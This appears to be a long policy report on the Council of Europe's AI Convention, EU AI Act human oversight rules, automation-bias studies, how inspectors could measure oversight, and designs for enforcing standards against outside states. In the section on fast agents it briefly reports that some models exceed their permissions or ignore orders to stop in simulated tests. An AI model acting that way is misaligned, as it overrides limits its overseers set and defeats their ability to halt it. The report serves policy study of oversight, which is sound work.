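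The other evidence is that machines improve. Serious-crash figures for Waymo's taxis already suggest that a car can be safer without a person at the controls. Deciding a benefits claim is a different task, and may need more of the distinctive features of human judgement, which Amoroso considers automated processes unlikely to match in the foreseeable future. But a duty justified by people catching what machines miss lasts only as long as people can still do so, and may end sooner for some decisions than for others.

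Even if courts accepted the argument, it would not create the same minimum everywhere. According to the commentary, the Convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations, so the duty would have to come from law that already binds each state. In Europe, people can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, which can issue binding judgments. The United States, Canada and Japan are outside its jurisdiction. Amoroso notes that other human rights bodies take a similar view of positive obligations, but they generally have less power to make governments comply. The duty would be easiest to enforce in Europe, where 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members already come under the EU's AI Act.

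### What a party can leave out

The Convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs the benefits office's AI system. For all other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the Convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. According to the commentary, these can include voluntary measures. A party has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

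The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three such declarations. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to refuse loans in Oslo, Kyiv and Paris.

| Where the bank refuses the loan | What the declaration promises for private companies |
|---|---|
| Oslo | Norway will apply the Convention's principles and obligations |
| Kyiv | Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures" |
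| Paris | The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act |

Norway has committed to more than Ukraine, which could rely on a voluntary code for banks. But even the obligations Norway will apply do not require a person to review a bank's refusal of credit. Only the EU's declaration leads to a requirement for human oversight, through the AI Act, which treats systems that assess people's credit as high-risk.

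The EU can therefore change how it carries out the Convention by amending its own law. The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026, and six weeks later its member governments approved the delay to the AI Act's human oversight requirements. The Convention was not yet in force, but even if it had been, it probably would not have prevented the delay, because it sets no deadline for applying human oversight and no minimum level of oversight.

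The Convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Ordinary police work remains covered, including the use of an AI system to help detectives investigate burglaries. An intelligence service could use the same system outside the Convention. *Gradual Disempowerment* warned that states may come under pressure to hand more of their defence to AI, and the Convention would not stop them from doing so.

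Research and development are also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The text does not settle whether a model a company uses only in its own laboratory counts as available. If such a model does not count, the Convention mostly does not cover how AI companies supervise their unreleased systems, and rules on that supervision are among the easiest for a company to escape by moving.

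Federal countries can limit their obligations further. Under Article 33, a party such as the United States or Canada could reserve the right to take on only those obligations that fit its own division of powers. The Convention would still bind its central government, which would only have to recommend the Convention to states or provinces on matters they control. An American state might therefore be able to repeal its law on human review without any breach of the Convention.

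A party may also be able to ratify without changing any of its rules. Many articles require it to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe's commentary confirms that existing ones can be enough. Administrative guidance, circulars and industry agreements can count as well as laws. This flexibility suits countries with very different legal systems and spares governments with good rules from rewriting them, but it makes undercutting hard to identify. Two governments can both call their oversight "adequate" when one gives officials an hour per case and the other a minute, whereas a bank's capital can be measured against a minimum of 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

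### Reports but no penalties

Once the Convention is in force, each party has to report on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of their governments. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help to settle disputes, but its recommendations are not binding. If one party thinks another has broken the Convention, the two are supposed to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

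The AI Convention does not provide for fines, trade measures or inspections. The conference can exclude a party from its work if the Council of Europe has expelled that state for seriously violating the organisation's basic principles, but it cannot exclude a party merely for neglecting the convention. A party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

Like the AI Convention, the Basel accord has no penalties, but its members grade each other's rules, while governments under the Convention describe their own performance. The conference could improve on this by using the report format to ask, for example, how many cases an official reviews in a day and how often officials overrule the system. But it has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a government that doesn't want to give such figures could block the requirement.

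In the earlier game between two states, the Convention would add no penalty for loosening a rule beyond possible embarrassment. It was not meant to be such a deterrent. The accompanying commentary says that the Convention "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI. Unlike the shipping conventions, it does not require parties to hold foreign products to the same standard as their own.

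The Convention may affect foreign companies through public purchasing, because it covers the systems that authorities buy. A company in a country that never joined could sell to a benefits office in Oslo only if the office could use the product in line with the Convention. If Norway interpreted Article 15 as requiring human review, the product would have to allow for it. But Norway would have chosen that requirement itself, and another party could buy a system that doesn't allow for human review.

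### What a later agreement could build on

The Convention is binding, unlike most international statements on AI, and the only reservation it allows is for federal states. A government could not join and formally exempt itself from Article 8 or Article 26. But legal force is not enough to make states keep to a minimum standard. Lenders helped to enforce the non-binding Basel standards, and no comparable group currently has a financial reason to care whether a state complies with Article 15.

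Article 22 lets parties give people more protection than the Convention does, so a country that wants a strict right to human review can adopt one. The parties will also share a definition of AI, which the negotiators took from the OECD, and a forum for exchanging information about risks. These could help with coordination problems, such as agreeing on a common form for reporting AI failures.

The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and a protocol on human oversight could be one of them. Adopting one would probably be easier than amending the Convention, since an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

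When Canada and Japan signed, the Council of Europe (2025) announced that countries from all over the world could join the Convention once it was in force. Under the text, however, a state that did not take part in the negotiations, such as China or India, needs an invitation, and every existing party has to consent to it. A single party could therefore keep out a country that the others wanted to admit.

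### One ratification out of five

The Convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified the Convention, and it did so at a meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). News reports up to early December mention no other ratification.

Britain, France, Norway and Moldova have not ratified the Convention, and France has not signed it in its own name. Some web pages state that the Convention took effect in 2025. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives the date as 1 November and wrongly lists all four countries among those that had ratified.

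The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The other two can come from any signatory, including the EU, which is not a member. All 27 EU states are members, but none has signed separately. Unless some do, the three required from members will have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

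Signing has been slow but has not stopped. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reported that sixteen states and the EU had signed after one year. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania have signed since. A conference in Zurich in September 2026 discussed Switzerland's path to ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

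If Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay all ratified, the Convention could enter into force with the EU as the only large market among its parties. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts at the fifth ratification. If that ratification came on 15 December 2026, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, and the first five parties would have until the spring of 2029 to report on what they had done.

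## Can human oversight be written as a rule that inspectors can check?

An outsider can find a bank's capital in its accounts, test a ship's fire doors by closing them, and calculate a company's tax rate by dividing its tax by its profit. Human oversight is harder to check because it depends on the overseer's judgement. An inspector at a benefits office can see that an official approved an AI-drafted refusal, but not whether she thought about it. A rule on oversight would therefore have to use something inspectors can observe, such as the time she had to review the draft or the share of mistakes she catches. The rule would protect applicants only if offices that did well on that measure also made fewer wrong decisions.

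### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight, which is due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
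- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or overrule or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

An inspector could check the last two by running a test case, overruling the system and then pressing the button. The others are harder to check because they describe what a person knows or keeps in mind. A company could add a slide about automation bias to a training course and claim to have dealt with the problem.

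Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider builds the system. A separate article requires the organisation using it, such as the benefits office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Article 14 requires only that oversight measures be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

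The EU AI Act's article on human oversight contains one numerical requirement. If a system that identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, reports a match, nobody may act on it until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector could count the signatures, but they wouldn't show whether either person had examined the match. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

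### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 gave overseers much of what the Act calls for. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. About 70 percent of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

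These physicians had training, more than twelve minutes per case and full authority to disagree. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals helps separate the two effects because it had a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

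The drop was much larger in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. A real product that was wrong 30 percent of the time might lose its users' trust quickly, so these figures probably overstate what happens in a clinic.

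The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An office could therefore weaken oversight without changing any written policy, by making the "overrule" form longer than the "approve" form.

People can also reject a machine's advice often and still absorb its bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, either alone, with advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, or with advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned users of the biased system that relying on it might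 lead them to discriminate.

In a study by the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, participants followed a biased AI system as often as a fair one. Even when a system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Yet participants with the biased system discriminated against women, whereas those without AI slightly favoured them. The stakes were only a few euros, but in later interviews participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The Lab concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

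The best evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial of real decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 cases at an American child protection agency, where teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting the risk that the child would end up in foster care. Children in those families later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group, although the teams did not investigate more cases overall.

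The trial tested whether the score helped people. It could not directly test whether people with the score did better than the algorithm alone, because letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done, and concluded that the teams with the score probably did better.

They suggest that the social workers did well because they had the new allegation as well as the past records the algorithm used, and because they discussed each case as a group. The physicians and radiologists worked alone, from much the same material the machine supposedly used. These working conditions may explain more of the difference in results than training does. An official who can telephone the applicant may catch errors that one with only the system's own file would miss.

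It is uncertain how far these findings apply to ordinary offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for being either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Still, the evidence shows that a trained person can miss errors in the output even when she has plenty of time to review it.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green also argues that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to buy an unreliable algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will check every decision. The public feels safer than it is, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

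Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. To avoid this, they say, an overseer needs to be explicitly assigned the job and trained for it, and to have time, resources, an understanding of when to act and the power to do so. They also want other people to watch for patterns across many decisions and to enforce the rules, which is closer to institutional oversight.

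This is a better standard than a signature on every file, but it does not fully answer Green's objection. The physicians in Pakistan had most of these things and still did worse when the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which an inspector cannot see in one visit. Green's remedy is to seek evidence in advance that the check works, and an inspector can at least examine that evidence.

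### One reviewer or twenty

Suppose the benefits office has 960 AI-drafted decisions a day and one reviewer who works eight hours, which gives her 30 seconds for each case. If every case needed ten minutes, she could review 48 a day, and the office would need 20 reviewers. The costs below assume that a reviewer costs €200 a day.

| | 30-second review | Ten-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per reviewer per day | 960 | 48 |
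| Reviewers needed | 1 | 20 |
| Cost per day | €200 | €4,000 |
| Cost per case | €0.21 | €4.17 |

Ten minutes is not too long to spend on a difficult decision. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians took an average of 519 seconds per written case with an AI system's help and 565 seconds without it.

A rule could set a minimum of ten minutes per case, or a maximum of 48 cases per reviewer per day. An office that ignored it would save €3,800 a day, or €950,000 over 250 working days. If inspectors caught such an office one year in four, the penalty would have to exceed €3.8 million to deter it. A state that dropped the rule would offer the same saving to every bank or insurer that has people review its decisions. The saving is a large share of what a bank spends on reviewing, but whether the bank would move there depends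 more on the saving's share of its total costs, which may be small.

For the same €200, the reviewer could instead spend ten minutes on each of 48 randomly chosen cases and leave the other 912 unreviewed. If 4 percent of the decisions were wrong and she recognised every error in her sample, she would find about two a day, or 38 in a month of 20 working days. She would correct only one error in twenty herself, but the office would learn how often the system fails and could repair the system. A rule requiring ten minutes on every case would forbid this sampling, even though it might protect applicants better than a glance at all 960 cases.

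### Six things an inspector could measure

| Measure | What the inspector checks | How to comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | How long each case was open | Staff leave files open while doing something else |
| Cases per reviewer | Staff lists and case totals | The office counts managers as reviewers, or the state exempts "minor" decisions |
| Rate of overruled outputs | How many drafts reviewers changed | Managers set a quota, or staff change trivial details |
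| Detection of planted errors | How many deliberate mistakes reviewers catch | The office plants obvious errors or warns staff that a test is coming |
| Power to stop the system | Whether the button works | Staff have a button but get into trouble for using it |
| Logs | What the system and the reviewer did | The software records clicks that say nothing about reading |

Inspectors can easily check reviewers' time and caseloads, and the findings are hard to dispute. These figures cannot prove that anyone reviewed a case properly, but inspectors can use them to establish when a proper review was impossible. For example, a reviewer with 960 cases has not given each of them ten minutes, even if that is the office's policy.

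The share of outputs that reviewers overrule is a weak measure of how well they review. If 40 of 1,000 draft decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrules exactly those 40. A careless reviewer who overrules 40 at random will, on average, correct one or two errors and spoil 38 good decisions. Both reviewers have a rate of 4 percent. Comparing rates between workplaces doesn't help much either. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed the recommendations they received much less often, but neither figure shows who decided well. A rate close to zero over thousands of cases might still justify an inspection visit, unless the system is very accurate.

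Planting errors comes closest to measuring whether reviewers catch wrong decisions, which is the purpose of the rule. An inspector could slip 50 wrong refusals into the office's normal workload and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40, their true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent, so 50 errors are enough to identify a very bad office but not to rank two decent ones. The inspector would also have to count how many correct decisions the reviewers overturn, because a reviewer who overturns every decision would catch all the planted errors.

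*Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that tests with planted errors can overstate how often reviewers catch mistakes, and cites earlier research in which people were more likely to miss what they were looking for when it was rare. A test with many errors may therefore make reviewers look more alert than they are on a normal day. The inspector should choose the errors, model them on real ones, keep them rare and tell nobody when they are coming.

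The same work suggests a more useful kind of log. In it, reviewers checked briefs that sometimes contained a wrong figure. They corrected the error in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews where they looked up no such line. The reviewers were AI models rather than people, so the result is only a hint. But an inspector would learn more from a log that records whether an official opened the applicant's rent agreement before confirming a refusal than from one that records only when she clicked. Staff might then open documents without reading them, much as banks learned to exploit risk weights.

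A stop button is easy to inspect, like the tanker equipment Mitchell studied, but it helps only if someone notices that the system should stop. A minimum standard would probably need to combine a limit on caseloads, a working power to overrule and stop the system, and unannounced tests with planted errors. An office could cheat on any one of these, but good results are harder to fake in a test the inspector designs.

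A government could also cheat by adopting all three requirements and then exempting most decisions, or by testing each office only once in ten years. To detect this, other governments would have to compare test results and inspection rates as well as laws, which the Basel reviewers do not do for bank supervision.

### Agents that act faster than anyone can read

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and email, with little human involvement. Suppose an agent in the benefits office takes five actions a second, such as opening a record or requesting a document. That is 18,000 actions an hour, and a person who spent 30 seconds reviewing each one would need 150 hours to review them all.

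A study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. That figure will soon be out of date as agents take on longer tasks. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same level of reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work and 29.6 percent of the second's. A rule requiring people to review 30 percent of every agent's work would therefore be enough for the second system but not the first.

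Oversight of a fast agent has to consist largely of permissions, monitoring and the power to stop it. The benefits office could let its agent request documents and draft letters but require an official's approval before it stops a payment. An alarm could sound if the agent closed more than 100 claims in an hour. Someone on duty would need the authority to shut it down, but if finding that person took ten minutes, the agent would perform another 3,000 actions in the meantime. A limit on what the agent can do without approval therefore protects applicants better than a stop button alone.

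Inspectors can check much of this, perhaps more easily than an official's attention. They could tell a test copy of the agent to stop a payment and see whether the software blocks it, or trigger the alarm and time the response. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that some models exceed their permissions or ignore an order to stop in simulated tests, so inspectors should not rely on the agent's instructions. The software that blocks payments has to be in the payment system, where the agent cannot change it.

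An office could still meet the rule without overseeing the agent properly. It could give the agent a permission as broad as "process claims", or send alarms to an inbox nobody reads. It could also ask an official to approve so many actions that she approves them without checking, which brings back the problem of 960 cases a day.

The law does not yet provide for this kind of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares regimes in the EU, India, the United States and China, and finds that the EU's AI Act covers an agent's actions only by requiring a stop button and by placing general duties on the organisation that uses the agent. In one of its examples, a diagnostic system in an Indian clinic can order a further test without anyone's approval. The system would comply with the Indian rules that apply to it, and with the AI Act if its maker sold it in the EU.

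### Technical standards are still drafts

Technical standards are supposed to turn general duties such as Article 14 into instructions engineers can follow. Once the EU has officially cited a European standard for the AI Act, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. The standard could therefore determine what an inspector looks for.

The European draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. In February 2026, VDE, a German engineering association, still expected Part 1 of the series to cover the subject, according to its *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026). By May, the draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging, and human oversight had moved to Part 3. BSI, Britain's standards body, published the draft of Part 3 for comment on 30 July as *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*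 (2026), and the German edition is dated September.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 3 as containing both requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Part 3 is not specific to any sector, so it can hardly prescribe ten minutes per case for both mammograms and housing benefit claims, though it could require each organisation to set a figure and justify it. An inspector could then hold a benefits office to its own figure, but another office could choose a lower one.

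The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which reached the draft-for-comment stage in November 2025. Its published scope covers guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems for all types of organisation. Guidance can give countries a shared vocabulary, which would help with a coordination problem, but nobody can fail an inspection for ignoring it.

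Standards for logging are further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international logging standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. If systems in different countries kept compatible logs, inspectors could at least compare caseloads and review times across borders.

### How a November 2026 index scores oversight of agents

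The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published the first edition of its index in November 2026. A team mainly from Chinese institutions, with a co-lead from Cambridge, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public documents up to 31 August. One indicator, on AI agents, covers whether official documents limit what agents may do and whether those documents require human oversight, takeover or prior authorisation for high-risk operations. It also covers legal responsibility, records of agents' actions, and what regulators have done about specific products.

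The index has five tiers: S (the highest), A, B, C and D. About a third of the 24 countries reached S or A for agents, which the authors count as relatively stable arrangements. Only five did so on a related indicator of deployment controls, which includes whether authorities have actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system. The index does not combine its indicators into a ranking, and the authors note that failing to find evidence of a measure does not prove that a country lacks it.

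The agent indicator covers what governments have written and done. It does not test whether an overseer can stop an agent or notices when she should. Tier S requires human oversight, but tier A, the second-highest, requires only official requirements for agents, a rule on either permissions or human oversight, and some regulatory action on a specific agent product since 2024, which can be just a risk advisory. A government could therefore reach tier A by limiting agents' permissions and publishing a warning about one product, without requiring anyone to oversee an agent.

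## How could a minimum for AI oversight be enforced against states that stay out?

A state outside an agreement on human oversight has no duty to admit inspectors from member states, but members can set conditions for what enters their own markets, as ports do with ships. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this for AI. They designed most of them for the most powerful systems, so the proposals need some adapting before they fit the AI used by an employer or a benefits office.

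### Certificates for states

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify states, not companies. A state would get a certificate if it had written the international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Members would ban imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so that a leading laboratory's secrets would be kept from foreign officials. A small state that could not afford a technical regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

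The idea comes largely from aviation. ICAO audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment and can bar all of a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards. Unlike a port inspector, who judges one ship at a time, the FAA judges the state that supervises the airline. A careful airline from a lax country therefore has a reason to press its government for better supervision.

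Some members might keep buying from an outsider and leave the others to enforce the ban. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of each member's own certificate, so a member that ignored the ban would itself become an outsider. They accept that this could make the agreement fragile, because the departure of one of a few key markets could start a cascade that weakened or ended it.

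Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties as evidence that trade penalties work. In that study, treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But states may attach such penalties mainly to rules they already care about, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

Few states could qualify today for a certificate that required binding rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the EU had binding, economy-wide AI law in all four areas it compared, so the scheme would start with little more than the EU and perhaps one or two large states outside the survey. Japan and Kenya covered all four areas without any binding law. If the certificate also accepted guidance, states could qualify with rules that nobody has to follow.

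### Private regulators, product records and chips

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar body but leaves open how strictly it would monitor states. With the lightest monitoring, governments would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement and would under the Convention. The body could instead audit governments, as the IMO does, or send inspectors into large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. They also propose rewarding members, for instance with access to computing power or advanced AI.

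*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that private regulators check AI companies. A government would set the result it wants, such as hiring without discrimination, and license several private regulators that could show they achieve it. Every company selling AI in that field would have to hire one. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate.

In their example, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Canada licenses all seven, Japan the first six and the United Arab Emirates the last four. A company that hires the first regulator can sell in Canada and Japan, and one that hires the fourth can sell in all three countries. The law of the company's home state does not matter, so a careful company from a lax state can still sell in these countries.

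Shipping has the same danger, because the shipowner chooses and pays the surveyor. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the rating agencies that misjudged securities before 2008, and the American government's underfunded oversight of Boeing before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. They propose that governments measure each private regulator's results and withdraw its licence if they are poor. They argue that five or ten regulators are easier to watch than 1,000 companies.

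*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable record that would accompany each AI product. The record is modelled on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which became a standard requirement without a treaty because the US government demanded it from suppliers. The proposed record covers bias, energy use and data sources, but not human review. A field for human review would have to be added, and a seller could still fill it in falsely. Certificates for AI management have a similar weakness. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, they show that a company has an audited process for handling risks, not that a particular system is safe or lawful.

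Other proposals restrict chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would copy the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states agree on lists of sensitive goods and each controls its own exports. Buyers would need licences and might face quotas, and violators could lose access to software updates for their chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would trace chips through customs and financial records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict some research as well as chips.

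| Design | What members check | What an outsider loses | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The state's rules and how it enforces them | Exports to members, and perhaps chips | Bans on a country's airlines |
| Ho and colleagues | States, and possibly data centres | Access to computing and AI, and perhaps exports | IMO audits of flag states |
| Hadfield and Clark | Private regulators and their results | Nothing, if its companies hire a licensed regulator | Ship surveyors and rating agencies |
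| Wasi and colleagues | A record attached to the product | Sales to buyers who require the record | Lenders' scrutiny of banks |
| Chip controls | Who buys chips, and how many | Computing power | Arms export controls |

None of these designs uses a top-up charge like the one in the minimum tax, though a member could charge a foreign seller for every decision that no person had reviewed. At €4.17 a decision, the cost of a ten-minute review in the earlier example, the seller would save nothing by skipping the review. But while the top-up tax collects the money that the low-tax state did not, a charge for a missing review would not get anyone's application read unless the member spent the proceeds on its own reviewers.

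### A hiring service run from abroad

Suppose a supermarket chain in a member state receives 2,000 job applications and screens them through a service run from a state with no rule on human oversight. The service's AI system marks 1,900 applicants for rejection, and the contract requires a recruiter to spend ten minutes on each one. If the seller then dismisses its recruiters, the supermarket still receives a list of 100 names in the usual format.

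The member's labour inspectors can read the contract, the supermarket's records and any complaints, but they cannot enter the seller's office. They can check how long the service took. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,900 applications would take 40 recruiters a full working day, so if the list came back within an hour, nobody reviewed them properly. A seller that knew about this check would wait a few days before sending the list.

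The inspectors could learn more by submitting, with the supermarket's help, 50 applications from invented people who are clearly qualified but have something the system tends to mark down, such as a career break or a foreign diploma. If almost all of them are rejected, either nobody is reviewing the decisions or the reviewers are doing it badly. The inspectors would not need permission from the seller's government. But a very accurate system would pass the test without any reviewer, so a state that required a person to review each rejection would not find out that the seller had broken the rule.

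The inspectors could also demand logs showing who opened each application, and require the seller to appoint a local representative whom they could fine. They may not be able to demand the program's source code, because some trade agreements forbid governments to require access to it as a condition of entering the market, though Meltzer (2023) notes that there are exceptions for aims such as consumer protection. Logs are not source code, so this restriction should not cover them, but a seller abroad can forge them.

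If the seller refuses to cooperate, the member has little direct power over it, but can forbid the supermarket to use the service or fine it for doing so. The designs differ in how they would treat the seller even before it dismissed anyone. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, members would exclude it from the start because its state has no certificate, however careful its recruiters were. Under Hadfield and Clark's, it could sell as long as a licensed regulator vouched for it.

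### Why a service is harder to stop than a ship

A ship has to enter a port, where it can be inspected, but a small employer can buy an AI screening service online. Customs officers would not see the list of names the service sends by email, even if AI makes customs controls more efficient, as the European Parliament (2026) suggests it can. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that a coalition of democracies use "digital border measures" against uncertified AI agents, partly through payment systems. Blocking payments would stop some sales, but a seller could collect the money through an affiliate in a certified state.

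The seller could also let the supermarket download the model and run it on its own computers. Running a model takes much less computing power than creating one, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to use. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) points out that China releases several of its leading models this way. Once the model is on the supermarket's computers, there may be no foreign service left to exclude.

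The rule may also spread less widely than a shipping rule. A ship that needs working fire doors in Rotterdam has the same doors in every other port. But a hiring service can employ reviewers only for customers in member states, so the condition would protect applicants to the supermarket but nobody in the seller's own country. This is the best argument for certifying states, because to keep its companies' access, a state would have to adopt the rule for its own people.

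### Making the employer responsible

A member that mainly wants to protect its own residents can put the duty of oversight on the local user, in this case the supermarket. The EU's AI Act, which treats hiring as high-risk, will partly do this once its requirement that users assign competent overseers takes effect. The Act also covers foreign sellers whose systems' output is used in the EU. If the supermarket's own staff review the 1,900 rejections, it no longer matters that the seller has dismissed its recruiters. The user's duty also applies if the supermarket runs a downloaded model.

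This removes most of the reason to move abroad. The supermarket has to pay about €7,900 to review 1,900 rejections whether it buys the service at home or from an outsider, so the outsider's lax law gives its sellers no advantage in the member's market. The member then has to inspect its own employers, which is difficult because a country has far more employers than ports, and a supermarket may skip the reviews in the hope that nobody checks.

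Companies that insure employers against discrimination claims could help by asking for logs of human review and charging more if there were none, much as lenders charged more to banks with little capital. But insurers would do this only if they expected claims, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision. Insurers would have little reason to act until the law gave applicants that information and a realistic way to sue.

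Chip controls would do little about the hiring service because it needs little computing power and a cloud company renting out the computers cannot see whether a recruiter reads the applications. The licensing rules that Trager and colleagues sketch would cover large training runs and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Stauffacher proposes binding rules only for systems near the very top of the frontier and would leave rules on deployment to each state, so his agreement would not cover hiring.

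These controls suit the supervision of AI inside the companies that build it, where there is no local user to hold responsible. A laboratory training a very large model needs thousands of chips from a few suppliers. If those suppliers could not sell to non-member states, a lax state would have much less to offer the laboratory. Members would still have to find out how the laboratory supervised its systems, which they could not learn by counting its chips.

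The leverage from chip controls may not last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the controls transient because better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. The most advanced laboratories would presumably still want more chips than anyone else, so the controls would become less effective for older capabilities first.

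### Would trade law allow it?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict trade to protect safety, life or health, among other things, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use the rule as disguised protection. Trager and colleagues describe what a WTO panel would consider in deciding whether a restriction was necessary:

- how important the interest is that it protects;
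- how much the restriction contributes to protecting it;
- how much trade it restricts;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

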